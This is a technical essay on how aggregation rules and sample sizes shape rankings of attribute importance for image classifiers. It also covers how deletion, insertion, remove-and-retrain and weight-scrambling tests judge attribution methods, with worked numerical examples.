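Suppose an experimenter edits three attributes, one at a time, on the same ten images. Editing attribute A raises the classifier score by 0.6 on five images and lowers it by 0.6 on the other five. Editing B raises the score by 0.1 on all ten. Editing C raises it by 0.9 on one image and has no effect on the other nine.

| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
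| Signed mean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | B, C, A |
| Median | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Mean absolute value | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 | A, B, C |
| Root mean square | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 | A, C, B |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | C, A, B |

Each attribute comes first under at least one rule. None of the numbers contains any error, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rules.

A second problem appears when the ten images are a random sample from a larger dataset. Suppose C has its effect of +0.9 on one image in ten across the whole dataset, so that its true signed mean is 0.09. If K of the ten sampled images are of this kind, C's signed mean in the sample is 0.09 × K. B's is always 0.1, so C outranks B whenever K is 2 or more. K follows a binomial distribution:

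P(K = 0) = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

P(K = 1) = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387

P(K ≥ 2) = 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 = 0.264.

C therefore outranks B in about 26% of ten-image samples, although B has the higher mean over the full dataset. In another 35% of samples, C seems to have no effect.

Increasing the sample to a hundred images doesn't help. C then outranks B if at least 12 of the images are of the rare kind, which happens in about 30% of samples. This error rate is slightly higher than with ten images because C needs twice the expected number of rare images to outrank B in a sample of ten, but only a fifth more than expected in a sample of a hundred. With a thousand images, the ranking is still wrong about 11% of the time.

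A's rank is also unstable under the signed mean. If A's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative on each image, the ten effects cancel in 25% of samples. In the rest, the signed mean has a magnitude of at least 0.12, which is larger than B's 0.1. Ranking attributes by the magnitude of the signed mean would therefore place A above B in 75% of samples, and the direction reported for A would be due to chance.

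### When opposite effects cancel

Attribute A is a counterexample to Denton and colleagues' claim that a signed mean near zero implies that the classifier doesn't respond to the edit. A large signed mean does show that the classifier responds, because the size of a signed mean can't exceed the mean absolute effect. But a small signed mean is uninformative until the experimenter has ruled out cancellation between positive and negative effects.

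Cancellation this complete also happens with real images. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, tested a classifier that labels celebrity faces as attractive or not. They sampled 10,000 faces, changed hair or skin colour with a generative method called ImageCFGen, and compared each edited face's label with that of its unedited reconstruction. They also mirrored and brightened the images with ordinary image processing. Their bias measure is the share of faces whose label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose label changed the other way, so it is a signed mean of label changes. The table gives five of the nine changes they tried.

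| Change to the image | Labels that changed | Of those, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |

Brightening changed the labels of about 96 faces in every thousand in each direction, so it ranks first among the nine changes by number of labels changed and last by size of bias.

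Ranking brightening last is reasonable in an audit of systematic bias, because brightening doesn't favour either label. But Dash and colleagues also state that a classifier with zero bias on this measure satisfies counterfactual fairness, which is usually defined for each individual's prediction. A classifier that relabelled a fifth of all faces after a change of skin colour would fail that standard, even if equal numbers changed in each direction.

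Engineers met the same problem with the Morris method, which Morris proposed in 1991 as a cheap way to find the few influential inputs in a model that has many. The analyst picks n random starting points, moves one input by a step Δ from each, and calculates its elementary effects:

elementary effect = (output after the step − output before it) / Δ.

Testing M inputs from n starting points takes n × (M + 1) runs of the model. Editing one attribute on many photographs is nearly the same procedure, with each photograph as a starting point. The difference is that the size of an image edit can rarely be measured, so there is usually no Δ to divide by.

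Morris summarised each input by the mean and the standard deviation of its elementary effects. If the output rises with an input in some places and falls in others, the mean can be near zero while the standard deviation is large, so an analyst who looks only at the mean will miss the input. The now common remedy is to average the absolute values of the elementary effects, which gives a single number suitable for ranking. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, credit this remedy to Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*.

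The mean absolute value loses some of the information in Morris's pair, the mean and standard deviation. In the ten-image example, the pair is 0 and 0.60 for A, 0.10 and 0 for B, and 0.09 and 0.27 for C, which distinguishes all three attributes. The mean absolute value moves A out of last place but makes B and C look almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.09. According to Sarrazin and colleagues, Campolongo and colleagues showed empirically that the mean absolute value can serve as a proxy for the total Sobol index. The proxy is inexact because the total index depends on squared effects, and squaring puts C well ahead of B.

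### The noise floor

Absolute values stop real effects from cancelling, but they stop errors from cancelling as well. Suppose an edit changes nothing that the classifier depends on, but the editor also disturbs the texture of each image a little. The score then moves by a random amount, which here follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The signed mean of these effects approaches 0 as the number of images grows. The mean absolute value approaches

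0.15 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.12,

which would rank this harmless edit above B. Adding images only makes the estimate of 0.12 more precise. The score that a harmless edit receives is the noise floor.

In practice B's edit would contain the same noise. Its mean absolute effect would then be 0.145, and subtracting the floor of 0.12 would leave only about 0.026 of the original 0.1. Squared effects are easier to correct because independent noise with mean 0 adds its variance to the mean squared effect. For B, the mean squared effect becomes 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325. Subtracting the harmless edit's 0.0225 leaves 0.01, whose square root is the original 0.1. The noise barely affects A under either rule. A's mean absolute effect stays at 0.60, because noise of this size almost never reverses an effect of 0.6, and its root mean square rises only to about 0.62. The noise mostly distorts the lower half of a ranking,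 where the scores are close to the floor.

An experimenter can measure the floor with null edits, which go through the same procedure as the real edits without changing any attribute on the list. For an editor that works from captions, a null edit could be a rewording with the same meaning. For a generator with latent codes, it could be a step of the usual length in a direction that raters can't connect with any listed attribute. The steps are:

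1. Apply several null edits to the same images as the real ones, with the same settings.
2. Combine their effects with the same aggregation rule.
3. Compare each attribute's importance score with the scores of the null edits.

If there are 20 null edits, an attribute that behaves just like them has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring higher than all of them. Someone who tests 20 such attributes should expect about one to pass.

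A null edit has to disturb the image as much as a real edit does. Prabhu and colleagues' reconstructions with unchanged captions were much closer to the original photographs than the edited versions were, so a floor based on them would probably be too low. Mirroring, a different kind of null edit, shouldn't affect whether a face is attractive, but it changed 7.3% of the labels in the table above. The 10.6% for bangs and the 9.9% for brown hair are therefore weak evidence that the classifier depends on either. Mirroring doesn't involve the generator, so the floor for generated edits could well be higher than 7.3%.

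The direction of the changes still distinguishes the two edits. Of the labels that changed after the switch to brown hair, 70% changed to "attractive", compared with 53% for bangs. Noise with no preferred direction wouldn't produce a split as uneven as 70%. The signed measure can therefore detect a consistent effect even when the absolute measure is close to its noise floor, so both are worth reporting.

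### How published methods combine effects

Dash and colleagues rank attributes by a signed mean. For each face, they take the classifier's output with the attribute present minus its output with the attribute absent, then average these differences over all faces. They display the four attributes with the strongest positive influence and the four with the strongest negative influence. Pale skin most increased the classifier's tendency to answer "attractive", and baldness most reduced it. This ranking preserves the direction of each effect, but an attribute in the middle of the list could be one that the classifier ignores or one like A.

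In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) used a median over images to rank the importance of thickness, intensity and slant to a classifier of handwritten digits. For each setting of these attributes, they generated four digits in random handwriting styles and averaged the classifier's scores. They calculated Shapley-based importance from these averages, took the mean absolute value over the ten class scores, and then took the median over the test images of each digit. Slant and thickness ranked above intensity.

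The order of these operations affects the result. If thicker strokes raise a score in one handwriting style and lower it in another, the two effects cancel before the absolute value is taken. Effects on different class scores can't cancel, because the absolute value is taken before they are combined. The final median is zero for anything that affects fewer than half of the images, so it would eliminate C. The median protects the ranking against a few failed edits, but it misses rare, real effects.

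In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) adjust an image's latent code until the classifier changes its answer, then use separate attribute predictors to measure what changed in the picture, instead of editing a chosen attribute. Some images move from a negative answer to a positive one and others move the other way, so a plain average would mix the two directions. Suppose the lipstick score rises by 0.4 when one face changes to "young" and falls by 0.4 when another changes to "not young". The average change is 0, even though lipstick goes with "young" in both cases.

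They describe two ways to avoid this. One is to add up absolute values, which loses the direction of each change. The other is to multiply each change by +1 if the image moved towards the positive class and by −1 if it moved away, which gives +0.4 for both faces. They used the second rule to combine 100 counterfactuals for each of three classifiers. It removes the cancellation caused by images moving towards different classes, but not the cancellation in attribute A. If lipstick made the classifier rate some faces as younger and others as older, the weighted changes would still cancel.

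Another problem is that the score measures how much an attribute changed when the classifier's prediction changed, not the attribute's effect on that prediction. An attribute that the generator tends to alter along with an influential one can therefore score highly even if it doesn't affect the prediction. The score also can't include attributes without labels. In one example from Goldwasser and Hooker, the hair became visibly shorter as a gender classifier's prediction changed, but the importance scores didn't show this because hair length wasn't a labeled attribute.

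I don't think any one rule is best. A plot of all the effects for each attribute would make the differences between A, B and C easy to see, and the experimenter already has the data.

### Where the variation comes from

Another run of the same experiment could use different images, different random masks or generator seeds, or a retrained classifier. These are separate sources of variation, and a larger sample of one doesn't reduce the others. For a signed mean over n images with r random draws per image,

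variance of the importance score = (variance between images) / n + (variance between draws) / (n × r).

This assumes fresh draws for every image. If the experimenter reuses one set of masks on every image, the errors may point in the same direction and fail to average out. Here is the standard error, the square root of that variance, for an attribute whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 between images and 0.2 between draws:

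| Images | Draws per image | Edited pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.011 |

With a budget of a thousand edited pictures, editing a thousand images once each is much better than editing a hundred images ten times each. For a ranking of features in a single photograph, only the random draws of the edits matter. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) makes the same distinction. Local methods such as LIME vary because of their random sampling, while global scores vary because the analyst calculates them from a finite set of inputs and applies them to a whole population.

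Drawing more samples from one generator can't reveal its systematic biases. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues ran their analysis with two different types of generator and found different levels of importance, but a similar order for many of the most important attributes. This is some evidence that the top of the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the generator, at least for simple images of digits.

Retraining matters only if the ranking is meant to describe more than one classifier. If it is, the number of classifiers tested limits its precision. If retraining shifts an attribute's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, testing one classifier on ten thousand images still leaves an uncertainty of 0.05 in the next classifier's score. *AICO* (2025), which tests the significance of features in numerical data, reports stable rankings across independent rounds of training and testing, apart from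 small changes in the relative ranks of two features with symmetric roles. No sample size would settle their order, because the two features are equally important. Other importance measures ranked the same features differently, so a stable ranking isn't evidence that the chosen measure suits the question.

### Confident images and mixed groups

An average also depends on how many of the images are hard for the classifier. A given change in the logit changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1, which is probably why Denton and colleagues found larger effects on faces with middling scores. Suppose a classifier has a logit of 6 on clear images and 1 on unclear ones, giving probabilities of 0.998 and 0.73. Editing the fur lowers the logit by 2 on every image. Editing the ears lowers it by 4 on clear images and has no effect on unclear ones, where the ears aren't visible.

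| Share of unclear images | Fur, mean fall in probability | Ears, mean fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 0.149 | 0.082 |

With the same classifier and the same edits, the ears rank first in one dataset and the fur in the other. On the uncertain images, the fur edit lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, and these images dominate its average. In logits, the ears lead in both datasets, by 3.6 to 2.0 and by 2.8 to 2.0. Logits remove this reversal, but they also give weight to changes too small to alter an answer. Reporting effects separately for confident and uncertain images, as Denton and colleagues did in part, avoids having to choose between probabilities and logits.

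The same treatment helps when the images fall into groups that respond differently. In the ten-image example, A might have raised the score on five young faces and lowered it on five older ones. Its signed mean of 0 then describes none of the faces. The mean also depends on the mix of faces. With seven young faces and three older ones, it would be 0.24, and A would rank first. Listing +0.6 for young faces and −0.6 for older ones shows both effects and doesn't depend on the mix. However, the experimenter must have recorded the grouping variable, and searching through many possible groupings will turn up some apparent differences by chance.

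Sometimes the groups of faces differ between attributes unintentionally. Dash and colleagues tested each attribute only on faces that lacked it, since adding blond hair to a blond person would be pointless. Their figure for blond hair therefore describes people who weren't blond, and their figure for bangs describes people without bangs. If the classifier is less certain about one group than the other, the comparison is uneven even if the edits are perfect.

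### How certain is a rank?

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking would change with other images. From n images, the experimenter draws n at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate every importance score on this resample, rank the features again, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. If a feature's rank lies between 2 and 5 in the middle 95% of resamples, that range is its bootstrap interval. The experimenter doesn't need to run the classifier again, because each feature's effect on each image is already known. Each resample must use the same images for all the features, because the features were originally measured on the same images.

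In the ten-image example, one image shows an effect for C, and a resample contains that image K times, where K has the same binomial distribution as before. C therefore outranks B in about 26% of resamples, which is the right amount of uncertainty. But 35% of samples contain no such image. Every resample of those samples gives C a score of zero and ranks it below B, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the order, even though the sample has missed a rare effect. Sarrazin and colleagues also note that the bootstrap may be unreliable in small samples.

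Goldwasser and Hooker test a ranking by comparing the top-ranked feature with every feature below it, then doing the same for the next feature down, and stopping at the first comparison that fails. If this verifies K ranks at the 5% level, then under the test's assumptions the probability that all K are in the right order is at least 95%. Penzel and Denzler's shuffle test doesn't verify ranks, because it tests only one attribute at a time.

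The test has to account for how the top-ranked feature was selected. A feature often ranks first in a sample partly by chance, so an ordinary one-sided comparison with the second-ranked feature would find a difference too often. When the second-ranked feature is the hardest to rule out, the corrected test requires the gap between the two scores to exceed 1.96 standard errors at the 5% level, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. A lower-ranked feature can be harder to rule out if its effects vary widely.

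Setting the gap equal to 1.96 standard errors gives a formula for the number of images:

n = (1.96 / difference between the scores)² × (sum of the two variances).

B's effects don't vary and C's have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.0729, so separating B from C by signed mean takes (1.96 / 0.01)² × 0.0729, or about 2,800 images. Separating B from A takes about 140. Goldwasser and Hooker describe such figures as lower bounds and suggest adding a margin of perhaps 10%, which is small for a single test. With 2,800 images, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold, so the test would succeed about half the time. An 80% chance of success takes around 5,700 images.

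The formula also assumes that the two scores are independent and roughly normally distributed. Effects measured on the same images usually aren't independent. If images classified with low confidence show larger effects for both attributes, the difference between the two effects varies less than the formula implies, and fewer images are needed. An experimenter can account for this by subtracting one effect from the other on each image and using the variance of the differences.

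Adding images until the test succeeds makes a false positive more likely, because each extra look at the data is another chance for one. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence but stays valid whenever the analyst stops. The other discards the data for any pair of features that failed the test and draws a new, larger sample for that pair. Only features whose rank is still unclear need more runs.

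The tests never exceeded the chosen error rate on five datasets of numerical records, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. But on a set of German credit records with 20 features, the test at the 5% level couldn't verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. At the 20% level, the median number of verified ranks was only two, so a full ordered list would have been mostly guesswork below the first few places. All of this instability came from the random sampling inside the Shapley calculation, since the input and the classifier stayed the same.

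### Scores and rankings settle at different sample sizes

A ranking can become stable while its scores are still imprecise. Suppose two attributes score 0.60 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. The second score could easily be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, but the order is hardly in doubt because the gap of 0.40 is almost six times its standard error of 0.07. Conversely, scores of 0.100 and 0.099 with standard errors of 0.001 are accurate to about 1%, but their order is still close to a guess.

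Sarrazin and colleagues studied convergence in three models of river flow, with 5, 13 and 50 parameters. They distinguished convergence of the scores, of the ranking, and of screening, which separates the inputs that matter from those that don't. Ranking and screening could both converge before the scores. In an earlier study that they cite, the Sobol indices needed a base sample of 12,000 to converge, but fewer than 2,000 were enough to rank the most important inputs. In another, a base sample of 25 for the Morris method was enough for screening but could be too small for ranking.

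They measured all three kinds of convergence with the bootstrap. The scores have converged when the widest 95% interval for any input is narrower than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. For screening, the same limit applies only to the inputs with scores below 0.05. For the ranking, they compare pairs of resamples and calculate how far the inputs move:

average movement = sum of (change in rank × weight) / sum of the weights,

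where an input's weight is the square of its higher score in the two resamples. They consider the ranking converged when this average is below 1 in 95% of the pairs.

The weights reduce the effect of order changes among unimportant attributes, which are common and rarely matter. Suppose four attributes score 0.70, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.04. The weighted average movement is 0.006 if the last two exchange scores in another resample, and 0.996 if the first two do. The Spearman correlation is 0.8 in both cases, although only the second exchange changes the order of important attributes.

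But 0.996 is still below the threshold of 1, so a ranking whose top two attributes change places in half of all resamples would count as converged. That may be acceptable for deciding which parameters of a river model to study first, but it is too lenient for identifying the attribute an image classifier depends on most. For that purpose, it is better to report how often each attribute ranks first. Sarrazin and colleagues also found that the sample size needed for convergence varied from case to case, and they advise against general rules for choosing it.

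## Which tests can judge a ranking when the true one is unknown?

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong, because a biased procedure makes the same error on every sample. When the true order is unknown, researchers test what should follow if the ranking is correct. For example, if the beak matters most, removing it should make the classifier's score fall quickly. Scrambling the classifier's weights should also change the ranking. Researchers designed most of these tests to compare attribution methods, so the results don't always apply to a ranking of features.

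### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on what people find plausible, so they proposed two scores that use only the classifier's output.

For deletion, the experimenter removes the regions of a photograph in order of claimed importance, runs the classifier after each step, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. A low score is good, because it means that the probability fell early. For insertion, the experimenter starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the regions in the same order, so a large area is good. With n regions of equal size, and sₖ for the probability after k steps, either area is

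(1/n) × (s₀/2 + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + sₙ/2).

Suppose a photograph of a bird has four equal regions, showing the beak, the tail, the wings and the sky. The classifier gives the correct species a probability of 0.1 for an empty picture. The probability rises by 0.6 if the beak, the tail or both are visible, and by 0.2 if the wings are visible. The sky has no effect, so the full photograph scores 0.9.

The probability starts at 0.9 and becomes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing the beak, tail, wings and sky in that order. The deletion score is (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.45. For an empty picture, the probability starts at 0.1 and becomes 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 after adding the same parts in the same order, so the insertion score is (0.05 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.45)/4 = 0.70.

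| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, tail, wings, sky | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Wings, beak, tail, sky | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Beak, wings, tail, sky | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Across all orders, the best deletion score is 0.45 and the best insertion score is 0.75, but no order achieves both. Getting the best deletion score requires removing the beak and the tail together, since either can replace the other. For insertion, it is better to add just one of them and then move on to the wings. The two tests can also disagree on real networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) shows a photograph for which deletion and insertion put different attribution methods first.

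When the deletion and insertion tests use the same empty picture, any disagreement between them comes entirely from interactions between regions. If a classifier just adds up a contribution from each region, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves always sum to the full picture's score plus the empty picture's score, so the order that does best on deletion also does best on insertion. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that inserting the most important regions first produces the same pictures as deleting the least important first, provided that deletion continues until the picture is empty. Insertion therefore checks the bottom of the ranking rather than providing an independent kind of evidence.

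Each test score applies to one ranking of the regions in one image, though researchers usually average the scores over many images to rank attribution methods. A good test score shows that changing the regions in that order moves the classifier's score quickly. Other orders can do equally well, since swapping the beak and the tail in the table leaves the test score unchanged.

When the features are a few named parts, an experimenter can score every possible order and see how far a ranking is from the best one. This takes very little computing, because four parts have only 16 combinations of visible and hidden, and five have 32. Scoring every order is impossible for the 50,176 pixels of a typical photograph, so a ranking's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another method or of a random order.

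### Testing a ranking with the perturbation that produced it

One-at-a-time removal and deletion both start by covering a region and recording how much the score falls. If the classifier adds up separate contributions from the regions, ranking them by these falls guarantees the best possible deletion score, whatever caused the falls, because the experimenter removes the regions in order from largest fall to smallest.

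A deletion test can repeat a ranking's error instead of detecting it if both use the same perturbation. Suppose black patches over the sky lower the classifier's score by 0.3 because the classifier mistakes them for part of another object, while a black patch over the beak lowers it by 0.2. One-at-a-time removal ranks the sky first. A deletion test with the same black patches then removes the sky first and rates the ranking well because the score falls by 0.3.

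A good result in a circular test still shows that the effects of removing regions one at a time predict the effect of removing several together. A bad result is more informative. In the four-region photograph, removing only the wings has an effect of 0.2, and removing any other single region has an effect of 0, so the wings rank first. The best deletion order puts them third. This difference in rank shows that some regions can replace one another, which the single-region effects didn't show.

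The evaluation of RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, is partly circular. They dim pixels towards zero to make the heatmap and set pixels to a constant value to calculate its deletion score. This similarity gives RISE an advantage in the deletion test over gradient-based methods, which measure the response to tiny changes in pixels and don't use masks. The insertion score is more independent because the test starts from a blurred photograph. It doesn't start from a plain canvas because a classifier can mistake an oval region added to one for a balloon.

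A method can also optimise the score directly, as Schinagl and colleagues' trained explainer does. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues report in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking deletion metrics with the principled explanations*, showed that an optimiser can find removal orders that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves. The order with the lowest deletion score may therefore be the one that best exploits the classifier's reaction to unusual images.

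Testing a ranking with a different perturbation from the one used to make it makes the test less circular. If a ranking made with grey patches also does well when the patches are filled with generated content, the classifier's reaction to grey patches can't explain the result. But the choice of baseline can change deletion scores considerably, so a ranking may fail the test because of the new baseline rather than because the ranking is wrong.

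### When the score falls without lost information

The more pixels a deletion test removes, the less the image resembles anything in the training set. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

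The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to recover most of the original accuracy. The first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. Its deletion curve would fall steeply even if the pixels were removed in random order, so a steep curve alone is not evidence that a ranking is correct.

Comparing the curve with one for a random order only partly helps, because one attribution method may pick out a compact block of pixels and another scattered single pixels, and these patterns can disturb the classifier to different degrees. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimate how much of the loss of accuracy comes from the pattern. They blur pixels from most to least important and measure the area above the accuracy curve, F. They then blur the least important pixels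 first and measure the corresponding area, U. Each area is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts.

To separate the parts, they repeat both measurements with heatmaps that belong to other, randomly chosen photographs. They also shift each heatmap by 10 to 100 pixels, because ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre. A borrowed heatmap contains no information about the picture, so blurring in either order should destroy the same amount of information. The difference between the two areas must then come from artefacts. Writing Fˢ and Uˢ for the areas with borrowed heatmaps,

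artefact part of F − artefact part of U ≈ Fˢ − Uˢ.

Since the artefact part of U can't be larger than U itself,

artefact part of F ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ.

If, for example, F = 0.12, U = 0.02, Fˢ = 0.06 and Uˢ = 0.05, artefacts account for at most 0.03 of F and lost information for at least 0.09. Brocki and Chung found the bounds tight enough to rank four attribution methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all of which beat a random order.

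The argument assumes that losing information never raises accuracy. This is false when the lost feature is harmful, like the brightness that misled the earlier cat-and-dog classifier on blurred pictures. The method also compares attribution methods over a whole dataset, but someone ranking the parts of a bird could use the same idea by placing a beak-shaped patch over the sky. If that lowers the score nearly as much as covering the beak does, the drop from covering the beak is mostly due to the patch itself.

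To avoid large changes to the image, Nieradzik and colleagues use an adversarial attack, which changes pixels very slightly in whatever direction most harms the classification. They apply these changes in order of pixel importance and track the classifier's probability. They report that theirs was the only test to pass all their checks with simple comparison maps. It also ranked attribution methods more consistently than the other tests over 15 combinations of dataset and network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image, came first among 16 methods.

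That result needs some caution because the attack uses gradients, so the test may favour a gradient-based method for the same reason that a masking test may favour a masking method. Small alterations also keep the picture looking normal to people, but it can still be unusual input for the classifier, which is why adversarial attacks work.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fair test has to let the classifier learn what the removed pixels look like. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

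1. Use an attribution method to make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A sharp fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

They tested 18 attribution methods and variants this way, at five levels of removal from 10% to 90%, on ImageNet and two smaller datasets of food and birds. Training five networks for each combination requires 18 × 5 × 5 = 450 networks per dataset. They compared the methods with a random order and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier.

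Widely used methods did poorly. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random order, and SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Only two related methods clearly beat the random order: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

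ROAR judges an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest, retraining the classifier and measuring how far accuracy falls. If accuracy falls much further than under random removal, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones couldn't replace, and Hooker and colleagues think the original classifier very likely used it. If accuracy doesn't fall, they suggest that the removed pixels may have been uninformative to the model or that other pixels may have held the same information.

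Removing the top-ranked features and retraining the classifier tests a different network from the one that the heatmaps describe. Suppose a classifier identifies birds only by the beak, although the tail would work equally well. A correct ranking puts the beak first. If the experimenter removes every beak and trains a new classifier, it learns to use the tail and is as accurate as before, so the correct ranking fails the test because accuracy didn't drop. A ranking that put the tail first would also fail, although it is wrong about the original classifier, which never used tails.

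Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because, in their view, it measures how informative the pixels are in the data, while attribution methods are supposed to describe a particular model. They also doubt that retraining makes the constant fill colour uninformative, since the shape or position of the filled area can identify the object. For example, a retrained classifier could learn that a long grey triangle means "heron".

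Removing pixels doesn't always leave such clues. Hooker and colleagues checked the retraining procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this bad order look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until only the informative features remained. But they used a linear model, which is much less able than a deep network to find alternative evidence.

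In the equivalent experiment for a ranking of features, researchers remove all the beaks from the dataset and retrain the classifier, then do the same for the tails and the wings. The results show how much the task depends on each part. This helps someone design a new classifier, but it can't determine which part an existing classifier relies on.

### What Cai and colleagues changed

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR scores good methods poorly because the pixels it leaves behind still contain too much information. Attribution scores can be negative. For example, a bird's forked tail might be evidence for "kite" but stronger evidence for another bird, and so receive a negative score for "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, which leaves the negative features in place. With the better evidence gone, the retrained network learns to recognise kites by their tails.

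A feature can even raise the correct class's logit and still get a negative score, if the score measures the change in probability. Suppose the correct class is "kite" and the logits are 3 for "kite" and 2 for "hawk", with no other classes, so the probability of "kite" is 0.73. If a feature raises the "kite" logit by 0.5 and the "hawk" logit by 1.5, both become 3.5 and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.50.

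This diagnosis might also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the only two methods that beat the random order in Hooker and colleagues' results. Their scores are based on squares and variances, which are never negative, so they can't rank strongly negative features last.

The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. In one example with 90% of the features removed, this brought accuracy 6% below its level after random removal. But it doesn't solve the problem of redundant features, so Cai and colleagues also reversed the test, keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest and retraining. High accuracy now counts in the ranking's favor because it shows that the top-ranked features are useful, even if they don't include every useful feature.

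Two further changes bring the test closer to the original classifier and save computing time. KAFT-C starts with the original network instead of training from scratch, and it adjusts only the final layer, so the earlier layers still extract the same visual properties. It uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about a hundred times faster than full retraining. A companion version removes the features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and also adjusts only the final layer. An attribution method's grade is the area between the two versions' accuracy curves.

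| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST (digits) | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

All three methods did worse than random removal under ROAR on the three smaller datasets, and their order changed between datasets. Integrated Gradients led on all three datasets under the new tests, but on the transformer it was barely distinguishable from a random order. A version that averages Integrated Gradients over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

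Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled along the straight path from the baseline to the photograph. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)², which matches the earlier headlight detector when each input is 0 or 1. The function stays at 0 along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get an importance of 0.

The evidence that the new tests are better is partly circular. Results counted as support for the tests if they matched the order expected from theory: Integrated Gradients first, then SmoothGrad, then the plain gradient. When Integrated Gradients did badly on the transformer, the result was attributed to the method. That may be correct, but a test can't be used to judge a theory if the same theory is used to validate the test. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage because it uses the same baseline as the removal procedure.

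Retraining only the final layer weakens the objection that the retrained classifier differs from the original, but doesn't remove it. The new final layer may rely on a visual property that the earlier layers already extracted but the old final layer ignored. The shape of the masked area can also reveal the class, which makes a method look better rather than worse in a test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels.

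### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a much less demanding test. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change when what the network learned is removed. As Gevaert and colleagues describe the test, the experimenter makes a heatmap, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, makes another heatmap of the same picture, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two. The method passes if the correlation is close to zero. A method that produces the same heatmap both times, as an edge detector would, fails because its heatmap can't depend on what the network learned.

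Only the size of the correlation matters. Comparing the heatmaps by eye isn't enough, because a heatmap of absolute scores can look unchanged when strongly positive scores have become strongly negative.

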